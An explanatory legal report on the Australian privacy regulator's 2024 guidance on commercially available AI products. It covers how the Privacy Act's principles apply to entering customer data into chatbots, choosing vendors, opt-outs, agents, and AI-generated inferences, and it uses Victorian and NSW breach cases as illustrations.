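# The Australian privacy regulator's 2024 guidance on using commercially available AI products

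## What the guidance is and the law it interprets

On 21 October 2024 Australia's federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), issued a guide titled "Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products". The guidance covers how the Privacy Act 1988 applies to an organisation that uses an AI product somebody else built, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, an assistant that drafts emails or a service that turns meetings into minutes. These products process what people type, upload or say, which often includes facts about customers, patients or colleagues. Australia has no general AI statute. The main legal limits on what an organisation may do with those facts come from the Privacy Act, particularly its 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs).

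The OAIC released a second guide on the same day, for developers who use personal information to train generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content. The law firm A&O Shearman calls the two guides the "Business AI Guidance" and the "Developer AI Guidance". The OAIC counts an organisation as a developer if it fine-tunes a model, even one it bought from someone else. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. A bank that uses a chatbot as delivered needs the first guide, but if it fine-tunes the chatbot on its customers' letters, it needs both.

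In the OAIC's launch announcement, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said the guides "should remove any doubt" about how existing privacy law applies to AI. This overstates what a regulator's guidance can do, because the courts have the final say on what the Act means.

The guidance is intended for deployers, meaning individuals or organisations that supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Internal use counts, so an accounting firm that uses an AI tool to transcribe its own team meetings is a deployer even if no client sees the tool. The OAIC wrote the guidance mainly for organisations considering a purchase, but the guidance also covers free products such as public chatbots.

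The document opens with five takeaways and a quick reference guide that restates them at greater length. The body is organised as questions a manager might ask, with eight worked examples and, at the end of most sections, practical tips. The document ends with two checklists of five questions each, one about choosing a product and one about using it. The OAIC also publishes the takeaways as a single sheet, *Privacy considerations when using commercially available AI products*, and the checklists as a separate document, *Checklist privacy and use of commercial AI products*.

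### Who has to follow the Privacy Act

An APP entity is an agency or organisation that must follow the principles. The OAIC's product guide doesn't explain which bodies these are and refers only to organisations "covered by the Privacy Act". The developer guide lists Australian Government agencies, organisations with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million, and some others. The Act also covers a foreign company if it carries on business in Australia, which the OAIC assesses by checking whether the transactions that make up or support the business occur there. Companies that provide digital platform services to Australians will generally meet this test, so many overseas AI vendors probably have their own duties under the Act, in addition to those of their Australian customers.

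Two exemptions exclude much ordinary AI use from the Act. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less do not have to follow the APPs. A café owner who pastes customers' complaints into a free chatbot has probably breached no privacy principle, but a physiotherapist with the same turnover who pastes in patients' notes may well have, because the Act covers private health service providers of any size. The Act also covers some small businesses because of anti-money-laundering law. Ford reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* in June 2026 that the OAIC was updating its guidance on privacy duties under that scheme.

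Private employers also have an employee records exemption, which covers acts directly related to both the employment relationship and a record the employer holds about a current or former employee. The APPs may therefore not apply when an employer uses an AI tool to summarise a worker's performance reviews. The exemption does not cover screening job applicants with AI, because an applicant is not yet an employee. Recruitment is one of the OAIC's eight examples.

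Both exemptions were still in place in late 2026. After an earlier review of the Act, the government had agreed to revisit the small business exemption, but the draft privacy bill it released on 31 August 2026 changes neither exemption, according to Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia* and a note by the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026). Colin Biggers & Paisley advise clients to treat ending the exemptions as government policy, not proposed law.

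### One customer record in an AI tool

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer with a turnover of A$20 million receives an email from a customer who wants to delay a sofa delivery because she is recovering from hip surgery. Under the Act, her name, address and order are personal information, defined as information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. An order number alone would also qualify if the retailer could use it to identify her. Her remark about surgery is sensitive information, a more strongly protected category that also includes political opinions and religious beliefs. The OAIC also counts photographs and videos as sensitive information if someone could infer a person's race or health from them.

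The retailer collects all this when it keeps the email in its records. An employee then pastes the email into an AI assistant and asks for a reply and a one-line note for the customer file. The OAIC treats this step as a use of the information if the text stays within the retailer's effective control, for example because the contract and settings prevent the vendor from accessing it. The step is a disclosure if outsiders can access the text and it has left the retailer's effective control, even though the employee sees the same text box in both cases.

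Whether the retailer may use or disclose the customer's information depends on the purpose. The primary purpose is the one for which the retailer collected the information, here delivering a sofa. Using or disclosing it for any other purpose, called a secondary purpose, requires an exception, such as the customer's consent. Using AI to draft a reply about the delivery is arguably still within the primary purpose, because the OAIC distinguishes using AI as a customer service tool from purposes that are themselves about AI, such as training a model.

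Suppose an AI assistant generates the note "elderly customer, lives alone" about a 34-year-old customer who wrote nothing about her household. The note is still personal information, because the definition applies whether or not the information is true. The OAIC regards generating it as a new collection of personal information.

| Step | Principle | What the principle requires |
|---|---|---|
| Telling customers how the retailer handles their information | APP 1 and APP 5 | A clear and current privacy policy, and reasonable steps to notify people when collecting their information |
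| Keeping the email; generating the file note | APP 3 | Collection that is reasonably necessary, lawful and fair, usually with consent if the information is sensitive |
| Entering the email into the assistant | APP 6 | Use or disclosure for the primary purpose, unless an exception applies |
| Disclosing the text to a vendor overseas | APP 8 | Reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient does not breach the APPs |
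| Relying on the file note | APP 10 | Reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, up to date, complete and relevant |
| Storing the email and the note | APP 11 | Reasonable steps to protect them from misuse, loss and unauthorised access |

The OAIC gives some of these principles much more space than others. It mentions APP 8 by name only once, in an example about an insurance company. Neither checklist names it, although the first includes a question about cloud hosting. Many AI vendors run servers abroad, so a business that works only from the checklists could miss a duty under APP 8. The guidance also has no section on APPs 12 and 13, which let people see and correct the information an organisation holds about them.

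### What binds and what does not

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) are law, while the guidance is the regulator's account of what they require, and nobody can breach the guidance itself. Readers therefore have to work out which sentences describe a legal duty and which give advice. In the developer guide, the OAIC says it presents anything that is best practice, and not a clear legal requirement, as a recommendation or suggestion. The product guide has no such statement.

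The guidance tends to use "must" for legal duties, and the OAIC expressly labels its advice to keep personal information out of publicly available AI tools as best practice. But the wording is not always consistent. In the takeaways, organisations "should" conduct due diligence on a product, while in the practical tips they "must", though no privacy principle uses the term "due diligence". The takeaways also use "should" for updating privacy policies, which APP 1 already requires businesses to keep up to date. They make the rule on secondary purposes look stricter than it is, because they list only two justifications, consent and reasonable expectation. In the body, the OAIC calls these "common exceptions", because APP 6 has others.

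It is safer to look for a numbered principle behind a sentence than to rely on its verbs. This doesn't settle every case, because several principles require "reasonable steps", and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Suppose the furniture retailer never tested its assistant and then treated customers badly because of false notes. No principle mentions testing, but the retailer would have to argue that its steps under APP 10 were reasonable even though it had ignored the regulator's published suggestions. That argument looks hard to win. Following the suggestions doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the OAIC warns that its accuracy measures may not always be sufficient.

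Kind said at the launch that the OAIC expects organisations to be cautious with AI and "reserves the right to take action" where they are not. Being incautious is not in itself unlawful, so the OAIC could act only if an organisation breached the Act. It has new powers to respond to breaches, and in December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under them.

The guidance covers only the Privacy Act. The OAIC leaves consumer protection and online safety to other regulators, and for recorded meetings it points readers to state and territory laws on surveillance devices. An organisation whose chatbot satisfies every APP could therefore still face other legal problems. The National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, a government web page for businesses, gives examples. Misleading claims in AI-driven advertising can violate consumer law, harm from an AI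 system at work can raise safety issues, and company directors have a personal duty of care and diligence that extends to the risks of AI.

### Changes since 2024

The OAIC does not appear to have revised the guidance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists no event after publication in its entry *OAIC guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*. The August 2026 entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*, mentions no new version. According to the OECD, the OAIC wrote for the technology of the time and may issue further guidance. The OECD gives agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, as an example of a later development.

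The OAIC has published its later views in separate documents. On 13 May 2026 it added examples about AI to its guidance on APP 3, as RIMPA's *OAIC Updates Privacy Guidance on Personal Information Collection* (2026) records. The same month, its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) sought comments on a rule that, from 10 December 2026, requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) followed in September.

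One passage of the guidance is now out of date. In it, the OAIC said its advice would also help readers with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a set of ten guardrails from September 2024. On 21 October 2025, exactly a year after the OAIC's guidance, the government published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which replaces the ten guardrails with six practices and addresses developers as well as deployers. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2026) has the same six: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The department now marks the old standard as no longer in use and names the Essential AI Practices as its replacement.

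In October 2026 the OAIC rewrote the public statement about its own use of AI, removing a claim that it used none, but according to the APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* the new text still cites the old standard. This has little legal effect, because the standard never created obligations. Binding rules may come from elsewhere. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* treated the standard's 2025 replacement as a reason to doubt that the government would go ahead with the mandatory guardrails it had earlier proposed. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, a consultant's short essay, reports a plan to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. The first proposals concern large data centres and the training of frontier models, rather than uses such as a retailer's email assistant.

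The draft privacy bill would matter much more to that retailer. According to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, the bill would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a single test of whether the handling of information is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Kind had called for such a duty when launching the guidance. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the government is still considering the text.

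The bill would also change two definitions used in the sofa case. The retailer would disclose information whenever it made it accessible to an outside party, even if it kept some control. A contract limiting what the vendor could do with readable text would therefore no longer make this a use instead of a disclosure. The definition of sensitive information would narrow in one respect. In the department's example, an order for a halal meal would not be sensitive merely because a company could infer the customer's religion from it, but would become sensitive once the company drew that inference to send marketing about a religious festival. This is hard to reconcile with the OAIC's present view that a photograph is sensitive if someone could infer race or health from it.

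Colin Biggers & Paisley explain that, under the draft, a vendor that processes information on a client's documented written instructions would not itself breach most of the APPs, because the law would treat the client as having done the act.

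## Choosing a vendor and deciding what staff may enter

An employer has usually made the decisions that matter most for privacy before an employee pastes any text into an AI product. The contract and settings determine whether the vendor can read the text or use it to train a model, and how long the vendor keeps it. The OAIC therefore starts with the purchase. Its *Privacy considerations when selecting a commercially available AI product* is a checklist of five questions, each linked to a duty on accuracy (APP 10), security (APP 11) or use and disclosure (APP 6).

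### Five questions for a buyer

A buyer has to name the purpose of a product before judging whether it is fit for that purpose. The furniture retailer might want its assistant to draft replies about deliveries, or to decide which customers get store credit. Either way, the OAIC asks whether anyone has tested and proven the product for that use, and whether the retailer understands its limitations and safeguards. Credit decisions need more care, because the OAIC regards decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone as likely to be a high privacy risk. If the retailer couldn't explain how the product reached its answers, the product might be unsuitable for credit decisions but still suitable for drafting emails.

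To illustrate the question about training data, the guidance gives the example of a medical algorithm trained on data from Swiss patients. It may perform poorly in Australia, where patients and treatments can differ. A clinic that bought it could misdiagnose patients or worsen health inequality for people who are already vulnerable. A buyer can still choose a product that wasn't trained on Australian data, but has to consider whether using it would meet the buyer's accuracy duty.

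Asking what data a product was trained on is more useful for a diagnostic tool than for a general chatbot. The OAIC describes large language models as built from huge amounts of data from across the internet, so a retailer that asks about a chatbot's data will probably get an answer too vague to use. Testing the chatbot is more practical. The retailer could remove the personal details from a hundred old customer emails, run them through the chatbot and count the mistakes in the replies.

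The OAIC suggests searching for past security incidents and finding out how the vendor detects and blocks attacks. A search may also turn up government bans. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's guide *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), the Australian and Victorian governments have both banned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI product. The OAIC doesn't say how bad a record has to be before a buyer should reject a vendor. If the product has been fine-tuned on the buyer's own data, the buyer should check whether it resists queries designed to make it reproduce that data. For coding assistants, which often produce programs with security flaws, the OAIC recommends a risk analysis and countermeasures.

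The operating environment means where the product runs and what it can reach. The OAIC considers an on-premises system likely to be better for privacy than a cloud system, because fewer outsiders can get at the data. Running the product on premises does not limit access inside the organisation, however. In an example from OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), a manager asks an assistant for earlier documents about performance development and receives colleagues' completed performance plans, because the access permissions were wrong. OVIC lists such mistakes among the most common causes of the data breaches it hears about. A buyer should fix any loose permissions it finds before connecting the assistant.

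Finally, the buyer has to check whether the terms let the developer access what staff enter or what the product generates. Some vendors collect customers' text for further training, and personal information could then appear in an answer to another user. If the terms allow access, the buyer can look for a setting that turns it off, tell people about the disclosure, block personal information technically or forbid staff to enter it. The OAIC says bans and controls need to be supported by robust training and auditing. The checklist covers only access by the developer, but the full guidance includes a warning about other outside parties, such as a search engine that receives part of a prompt. A company that relied on the checklist could opt out of training and still send a customer's name to a search company.

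### Before and after the purchase

A privacy impact assessment examines how a project could affect people's privacy and how to manage, minimise or eliminate those effects. In its quick reference guide, the OAIC includes the assessment in the approach organisations "should" take, but in its practical tips it says only that one "may assist". Gordon and Burrett (2024), in *OAIC clarifies artificial intelligence (AI) privacy obligations*, a note for the law firm MinterEllison, followed the firmer wording and told clients to do one before they use an AI tool. This is sensible advice, but the assessment isn't mentioned in any privacy principle, so skipping it is not a breach in itself.

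OVIC tells Victorian public bodies that a single assessment of a business AI tool will probably not be enough, and that they should assess individual functions or business units. Under that approach, the retailer would assess delivery emails and recruitment separately, even if the same assistant handled both.

The OAIC also warns against a "set and forget" approach after purchase, using the hypothetical example of Zelda, an AI assistant that summarises customer interactions, answers questions and edits documents in the tone of a friendly colleague. Staff find Zelda very useful, and they may keep trusting it even as its model and training data become outdated and it makes more errors. The OAIC recommends regular audits, human review and training, which it links to the duty under APP 1 to have practices and systems that ensure compliance.

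The product in the Zelda example gets worse because it ages. A product on a vendor's servers can also change because the vendor updates it, and OVIC cites the steady release of new features as a reason for continuous monitoring. The retailer would therefore benefit from keeping its hundred test emails and testing the product on them again after each major update.

### The test for entering personal information

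Once the company has a product, APP 6 determines what staff may enter. The test has four steps:

1. Decide whether entering the information is a use or a disclosure.
2. Compare the reason for entering it with the primary purpose. If they match, APP 6 allows the entry.
3. If they differ, check whether the person has consented.
4. Without consent, ask whether the person would reasonably expect the secondary purpose, and whether that purpose is related to the primary one. For sensitive information, it must be directly related.

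APP 6 has other exceptions, such as where a law requires the disclosure or where it is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, but these will rarely cover routine office work. An organisation that relies on a secondary purpose should also enter only the personal information necessary for that purpose.

The guidance's first step, distinguishing a use from a disclosure, usually doesn't change the obligations under APP 6, according to *Chapter 6*, the OAIC's general guideline on that principle. The distinction mainly affects APP 8, the rule on overseas disclosure.

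An organisation must satisfy both parts of the fourth step. A notice can help show that people expected their information to be used for a purpose, but it can't make that purpose related to the original one. The OAIC requires more than a tenuous link for a related purpose and a close association for a directly related one. If a physiotherapist announced that patients' notes would help train a commercial chatbot, patients might expect that use, but it is hard to see how it is directly related to their treatment.

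#### An insurance claim in a public chatbot

In the OAIC's insurance example, employees experimenting with a public chatbot enter a customer's claim, including health information, and ask for a report on whether to accept it. This discloses the information to the chatbot's owners. The insurer can't avoid responsibility by saying that nobody authorised the experiment. The OAIC's *Chapter 8* (2025) explains that the law attributes an employee's unauthorised disclosure to the employer if the employee made it while doing their job.

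At the second step, the insurer has a decent argument that it collected and disclosed the health information for the same purpose, to assess the claim. The OAIC doesn't reject this argument, but says it would read an ambiguous purpose narrowly and points to the notice the customer received. If the argument fails and the customer hasn't consented, a report on the claim is probably still directly related to handling it, so the case depends on whether the customer would expect the disclosure. The OAIC thinks that expectation may be hard to establish if the insurer never specifically told customers about such disclosures, because many people worry about chatbots and privacy.

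The OAIC does not conclude that the disclosure is unlawful. An insurer with an unusually specific notice might comply with APP 6, although it would still have to meet the rules on accuracy and overseas disclosure.

#### Customer data in a controlled system

In the marketing example, a company wants to run a proprietary AI system over its customer data to produce tailored marketing recommendations. Its protections stop anyone outside the company, including the developer, from accessing the data, so entering the data is a use rather than a disclosure. If the company collected the data partly to make such recommendations, the OAIC considers the use likely to be consistent with the primary purpose.

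Marketing is an odd choice for an example about APP 6 because, as the OAIC explains in its general guideline, an organisation's use of personal information for direct marketing falls under APP 7 instead. The example doesn't mention APP 7, so a company that plans to send the recommendations to customers should also check it.

The company then decides to fine-tune the system on the same customer data as well. No additional data leaves the company, but improving a model is a different purpose from recommending products. Unless the company collected the data for this purpose, it needs customers' consent, or customers must reasonably expect the use. The OAIC says such an expectation will be difficult to establish in many cases.

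De-identifying the information may avoid this problem. The OAIC accepts that de-identification is related to the purpose for which the information was collected, and directly related if the information is sensitive. It also looked into reports that the radiology company I-MED had given patients' scans to partners to train AI. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Digital Bytes* (2025), the OAIC confirmed that sufficiently de-identified information is no longer personal information under the Act. Deleting names is not always enough, because the rest of a record may still identify the customer.

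### The recommendation on public tools

The OAIC's advice on public tools is simpler than the APP 6 test. The OAIC recommends, "as a matter of best practice", that organisations not enter "personal information, and particularly sensitive information, into publicly available generative AI tools", but it does not ban them from doing so.

Most versions of the advice in the guidance are limited to publicly available tools, but the insurance example refers to "AI chatbots" in general. Read literally, this would include a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, which would fit badly with the marketing example. The insurance example is about a public chatbot throughout, so the omission of "publicly available" is most likely a drafting slip. *GenAI tools in the workplace*, a December 2025 blog post by Le, an OAIC director, described the 2024 advice as applying to publicly available tools.

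#### What has gone wrong

A case from Victoria shows how little an employer may know about what its staff enter into AI tools. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), a worker at the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The worker's report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed good parenting. A department lawyer noticed the report's strange language about a week after the worker's manager signed it off. The errors did not change the outcome for the child.

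The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check, because browser logs showed only visits to the website. OVIC found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details, partly because names appeared throughout the suspect passages and colleagues had reportedly seen the worker enter clients' names before. OpenAI could then decide what to do with the information, and OVIC noted that the company could use text from the free version of ChatGPT to train its models or share it with others. Those were the terms in 2024. Vendors can change their terms or set different ones for business accounts, so an employer needs to check the current terms for the accounts its staff use.

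The figures on wider use are harder to interpret. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but a visit doesn't show that anyone entered a client's details. When the department asked these employees how they used such tools, ten replied. A review of 796 cases from the worker's unit found signs of ChatGPT in 100, but the signs were features such as American spelling and overly positive language, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about them.

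OVIC found serious breaches of the state's accuracy and security principles, because the department relied on general policies and had no controls aimed at generative AI. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar websites for child protection staff until 5 November 2026, and to stop them using Microsoft 365 Copilot, a business product. This was the first finding by an Australian privacy commissioner on an employee's use of generative AI, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *GenAI in the workplace*.

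The other well-documented case involved far more people. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The agency's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* put the number of people affected at up to 3,000. Its later *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirmed 2,031 and says the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and health information. The agency found no evidence that the data had become public, and has since introduced controls to block such uploads. GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) reported that the agency announced the breach only in October.

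Both agencies are subject to state privacy law, so neither case interprets the APPs. Le gives a federal example, a fictional insurer called CarCover, based on a real data breach notification. CarCover lets staff use their own accounts on public AI tools, forbids them to upload personal information and has software that detects violations. An employee still uploads a customer's hardship application to ChatGPT, the summary it produces understates important facts, and the insurer refuses the application. The software could report the upload but not prevent it, and CarCover later installs measures that block such uploads.

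### Business products on a vendor's servers

Many companies buy business subscriptions to assistants that run on the vendor's servers. These subscriptions fit neither of the OAIC's main examples. The text staff enter leaves the company, as it does with a public chatbot, but a contract limits what the vendor may do with it. Le accepts that entering information into a system on the company's premises or in a private cloud may not be a disclosure. For "enterprise licences to publicly available tools", Le advises companies to restrict training and data retention, but doesn't say whether entering information is still a disclosure or whether the 2024 recommendation still applies. OVIC's approach is clearer, with separate guides for public tools and for business versions such as ChatGPT Enterprise.

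Under the OAIC's guideline on APP 8, giving personal information to an overseas contractor is a disclosure in most circumstances. The OAIC makes a limited exception for services such as cloud storage, where a binding contract allows the provider only to store the information and give the customer access to it. Subcontractors must accept the same restrictions, and the customer must keep effective control of the information. Whether it does depends on matters such as who else can access the information and whether the customer can delete it.

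An AI vendor could offer a contract with all these protections, but the OAIC hasn't said whether the exception covers a vendor that processes a customer's email to write something new, as well as storing it. The exception probably wouldn't apply if the vendor had a right to train on the text. *Cloud computing and the privacy principles*, from Queensland's regulator, OIC Queensland, treats a transfer as a disclosure if the provider may access the information for its own purposes.

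It is safer to treat entering the information as a disclosure to the vendor. If the vendor is overseas, the retailer would then generally need an enforceable contract requiring the vendor to comply with the APPs, and would usually be accountable if the vendor mishandled the information. Treating the entry as a use instead wouldn't remove this risk, because the retailer would still legally hold the information and could breach the APPs through the vendor's mistakes.

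### Offering an opt-out instead of asking for consent

When a company can't clearly show that people would expect an AI-related secondary purpose, the OAIC advises it to seek consent "and/or" offer a meaningful and informed opt-out. The "or" is a problem because APP 6 has no exception for people who could have opted out but didn't. An opt-out helps only if it amounts to implied consent or changes what people reasonably expect.

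The OAIC's *Chapter B* (2022), its guideline on key terms, suggests that implied consent is hard to establish. Silence is rarely consent, and an opt-out is appropriate only in limited circumstances. The case for inferring consent from an opt-out is stronger if people probably read a prominent offer, could refuse easily and faced no serious consequences from doing nothing. The OAIC says organisations should generally seek express consent for sensitive information.

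Another factor is whether someone who opts out late can, as far as practicable, return to the position they would have been in had they opted out earlier. Fine-tuning fits this factor poorly because, as the OAIC warns, removing information from an AI system may be impossible. A customer who objects in June may be too late to undo training in May. Gordon and Burrett describe an opt-out as a way of seeking "explicit consent", but a customer who ignores an email has not explicitly agreed to anything. The OAIC offers its advice as a way "to avoid regulatory risk", and an opt-out may well make enforcement less likely, but a company that needs a firm legal basis should ask for consent.

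### Agents that fetch records themselves

The APP 6 test is easiest to apply when a person decides what to enter, but with an AI agent, the software may select the information instead. OVIC (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that plan, choose tools, take action and adapt, and gives handling complaints from start to finish as an example. Suppose the furniture retailer tells an agent to resolve a complaint about a late sofa. The agent searches the customer's emails, opens the one about her hip surgery and writes to the courier. Searching and reading the emails are already uses under APP 6, and the message to the courier is a disclosure. The courier needs the new delivery date but not the reason for it.

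To apply the test, someone has to know why the company collected each record. OVIC says this can be difficult even with ordinary assistants that draw on an organisation's files. An employee may receive information they are entitled to see without knowing why it was collected, and so be unable to judge whether they may use it. An agent makes this harder because it may act before anyone sees what it has found.

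The retailer would therefore have to apply the test to each kind of task and record in advance, and set the agent's permissions accordingly. The delivery agent could have access to orders and delivery emails but not to credit applications, and an employee could approve any message that sends health information outside the company. The guidance does not set out this procedure, but APP 6 also applies to uses that no employee chose.

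## When AI output counts as personal information

An employee who asks an AI product about a customer may get an answer that mixes facts with guesses and inventions. The OAIC applies the privacy principles to that answer as well as to the prompt. It argues that the definition of personal information includes false statements about a person, and that creating personal information is a way of collecting it. If both points are right, an organisation must comply with APP 3, the principle on collection, whenever an AI product generates or infers something about an identifiable person. The Act's wording clearly supports the point about false statements. The point about collection is easier to challenge, and most of the practical consequences depend on it.

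### Inventions about real people

False information about a person includes hallucinations, which an AI model makes up to fit a prompt, and deepfakes, which are fake or altered photos, videos or recordings of a real person.

The output still has to be about someone real. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads the OAIC's guidance as covering any output that appears to be about an identifiable person. The product guide's wording is a little narrower, as the OAIC includes invented output only where it "is about" such a person. The difference could matter for fictional characters. If a company asks a chatbot for a made-up complaint from "Sarah Nguyen", the complaint isn't about any of the real people with that name. But if the chatbot adds the suburb and employer of a real Sarah Nguyen, the company would find it much harder to argue that the complaint is fiction.

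A work health and safety training company used a chatbot to write fictional scenarios about psychological hazards for a course at Bunbury prison in Western Australia. The OAIC reports that one of the scenarios was a real case about a former employee of the prison. It gave the full names of the people involved and details from an ongoing court case.

The OAIC thinks the chatbot reproduced its training data, and warns that this is more likely when a model was trained on little data relevant to the prompt. The chatbot could also have found the court case through a web search, if it had access to one, since the case was still running. Either way, asking for fiction did not protect the company. Searching for the names online before the course might have revealed the problem.

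### Whether creating information is collecting it

Under the Act, an organisation collects personal information only if it does so "for inclusion in a record or generally available publication". The definition doesn't mention creating or inferring information. The OAIC nevertheless said in 2024 that collection includes creating information from other information an organisation holds. It repeated this in May 2026 in its rewritten guidelines on APP 3, which list AI as one way of creating information. It cites only its own 2024 guidance for the point, so the repetition adds no legal authority. The law firm KWM points out in *Out with the old, in with the new technology* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and do not change the law.

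The text of the Act gives a company some grounds to dispute that inferring personal information counts as collecting it. In ordinary English, collecting means gathering or assembling, and an AI assistant that guesses a customer's age from her email has gathered nothing new. APP 3 also applies only to information that an organisation solicits, which the Act defines as asking another entity to provide it. An AI model running on the company's own computers is not another entity. The OAIC answers this second objection by counting any active step to collect information as a request.

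The OAIC generally treats all personal information an organisation holds as information it collected. The best argument for this position is probably that APP 6 limits an organisation to the purpose for which it collected the information. If the retailer's guess about the customer's age counted only as a use of information it already held, only APP 6 would apply, but the guess would have no primary purpose to compare later uses with.

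Another argument for treating inference as collection, as the OAIC does, is that it stops companies from avoiding consent requirements by inferring sensitive information instead of asking for it. Suppose a supermarket infers from a customer's grocery orders that he has diabetes. If this counts as collecting health information, the supermarket usually needs his consent, just as it would if it asked him about his health, but it might not need consent if the inference were only a use of his shopping records.

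A case about facial recognition offers some support for the OAIC's view. The hardware chain Bunnings scanned shoppers' faces to identify people who posed a high risk of violence or theft. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which can review the OAIC's decisions, held in February 2026 that the Act permitted this. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, Bunnings could collect facial images and facial vectors without consent. Vectors are numbers that software calculates from an image, so describing them as collected fits the OAIC's view. However, Bunnings scanned faces and calculated vectors in one process, which is quite different from an assistant drawing a conclusion from an old email.

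The Privacy Act Review report, which the Attorney-General's Department published in February 2023, proposed amending the definition of collection to expressly cover inferred or generated information. The government agreed in principle that September, but the amendments Parliament passed in late 2024 did not change the definition. A company could argue that the proposal would have been unnecessary if the Act already covered such information. The OAIC could reply that the amendment would only have confirmed what the Act means. The draft privacy bill of August 2026 would make this dispute less important, because it would replace both APP 3 and APP 6 with a single test.

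#### Answers that nobody saves

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant whether a customer seems likely to complain, reads the answer and closes the window. The answer is personal information, because the definition applies whether or not anyone has recorded it. But the company has collected the answer only if it obtained it to include in a record.

In its 2026 guidelines, the OAIC says an organisation collects information even if it holds it for only milliseconds, and cites the tribunal's Bunnings ruling. That ruling concerns how long an organisation must hold information to have collected it, and doesn't remove the need for a record. KWM likewise says that information an organisation collects for a record counts even if the record disappears almost at once.

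This leaves a very small exception for AI products. Many save conversation histories, and the Act's definition of a record includes electronic devices. Even if the software deletes an answer immediately, a device has usually stored it for a moment. A company that wants to stay outside APP 3 would do better to prevent the product from generating personal information than to rely on users not saving it.

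### What generated information has to satisfy

If the furniture retailer's assistant writes a short note after every customer email, the OAIC's view is that the retailer must be able to justify each piece of personal information in the note under APP 3.

#### Reasonably necessary

The information must be reasonably necessary for the retailer's functions or activities. "Wants delivery after 14 June" easily meets this test, but "Sounds wealthy" probably does not, because the retailer can deliver a sofa without knowing it. The OAIC does not accept that information is necessary just because it is helpful or convenient, or might be useful one day.

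A recent ruling shows how strictly the OAIC applies this test. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, Kind (2026) examined 2Apply, an online platform that had processed more than 8.5 million rental applications. She found that its operator, IRE, had collected more information than it needed and had done so by unfair means. The excess information included applicants' gender, student status and citizenship, according to the OAIC's *RentTech platforms must stop unfair and excessive personal information collection*. KWM's *Dark patterns in focus* (2026) calls this a "notably strict interpretation" of the test.

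The ruling is about forms, not AI, but part of its reasoning applies well to the retailer's assistant. IRE promised estate agents complete applications that were ready to act on, but Kind said this did not justify collecting whatever a landlord might find helpful. A product that automatically fills in a profile of every customer has the same problem, particularly if nobody has decided what the profile is for.

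The tribunal is reviewing the IRE ruling, so the OAIC's 2026 guidelines describe the positions that rely on it as "not settled". The guidelines rely on the ruling for the view that APP 3 requires organisations to collect no more than they need, for several rental examples, and for treating manipulative form design as a sign of unfairness. The passages on generated information and milliseconds do not rely on it.

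The OAIC's public register, *Privacy determinations*, marks the IRE case "Finalised", but readers can infer little about the review from this, because the register gives the same status to a ruling against Kmart that was also under review. The OAIC's *Media centre* announcements from late July to early November 2026 include no tribunal decision on IRE. In *New APP guidance means you should consider checking your information collection practices*, a note for the law firm Clayton Utz, Klimt (2026) expects that courts or tribunals may moderate parts of the guidelines, but advises organisations to consider following them until then.

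#### Lawful and fair

Generating information is unlawful if it breaches another law, for example if an employer infers an applicant's disability in order to discriminate. It may be unfair if it is deceptive or unreasonably intrusive, and is usually unfair if the organisation does it secretly. The OAIC is especially concerned about companies that infer people's political views from their social media posts, because they never knowingly gave that information and the inference may be wrong.

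The 2026 guidelines add factors such as the risk of harm and whether the person is in a vulnerable situation. The OAIC also says notifying people is not enough to make a collection fair. A retailer therefore can't justify intrusive customer profiles just by mentioning them in its privacy policy.

#### Directly from the person

An organisation must collect personal information from the person concerned unless this is unreasonable or impracticable. This rule is awkward for AI because an inference about someone doesn't come directly from them. On the OAIC's view, an organisation would need to rely on the exception for every inference it generates. Government agencies have further exceptions, including consent.

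The exception is narrow because cost and inconvenience count only if the burden of asking would be excessive. The OAIC doubts that a company can easily meet this standard when it has an ongoing relationship with the customer, particularly for sensitive information. Under a strict reading of the rule, the furniture retailer couldn't estimate which customers might want a dining table, because it could email them and ask. The OAIC probably doesn't intend this. In its marketing example, it accepts that a company may use AI to produce tailored recommendations if it collected customers' data for that purpose, though it doesn't discuss whether the recommendations themselves satisfy APP 3.

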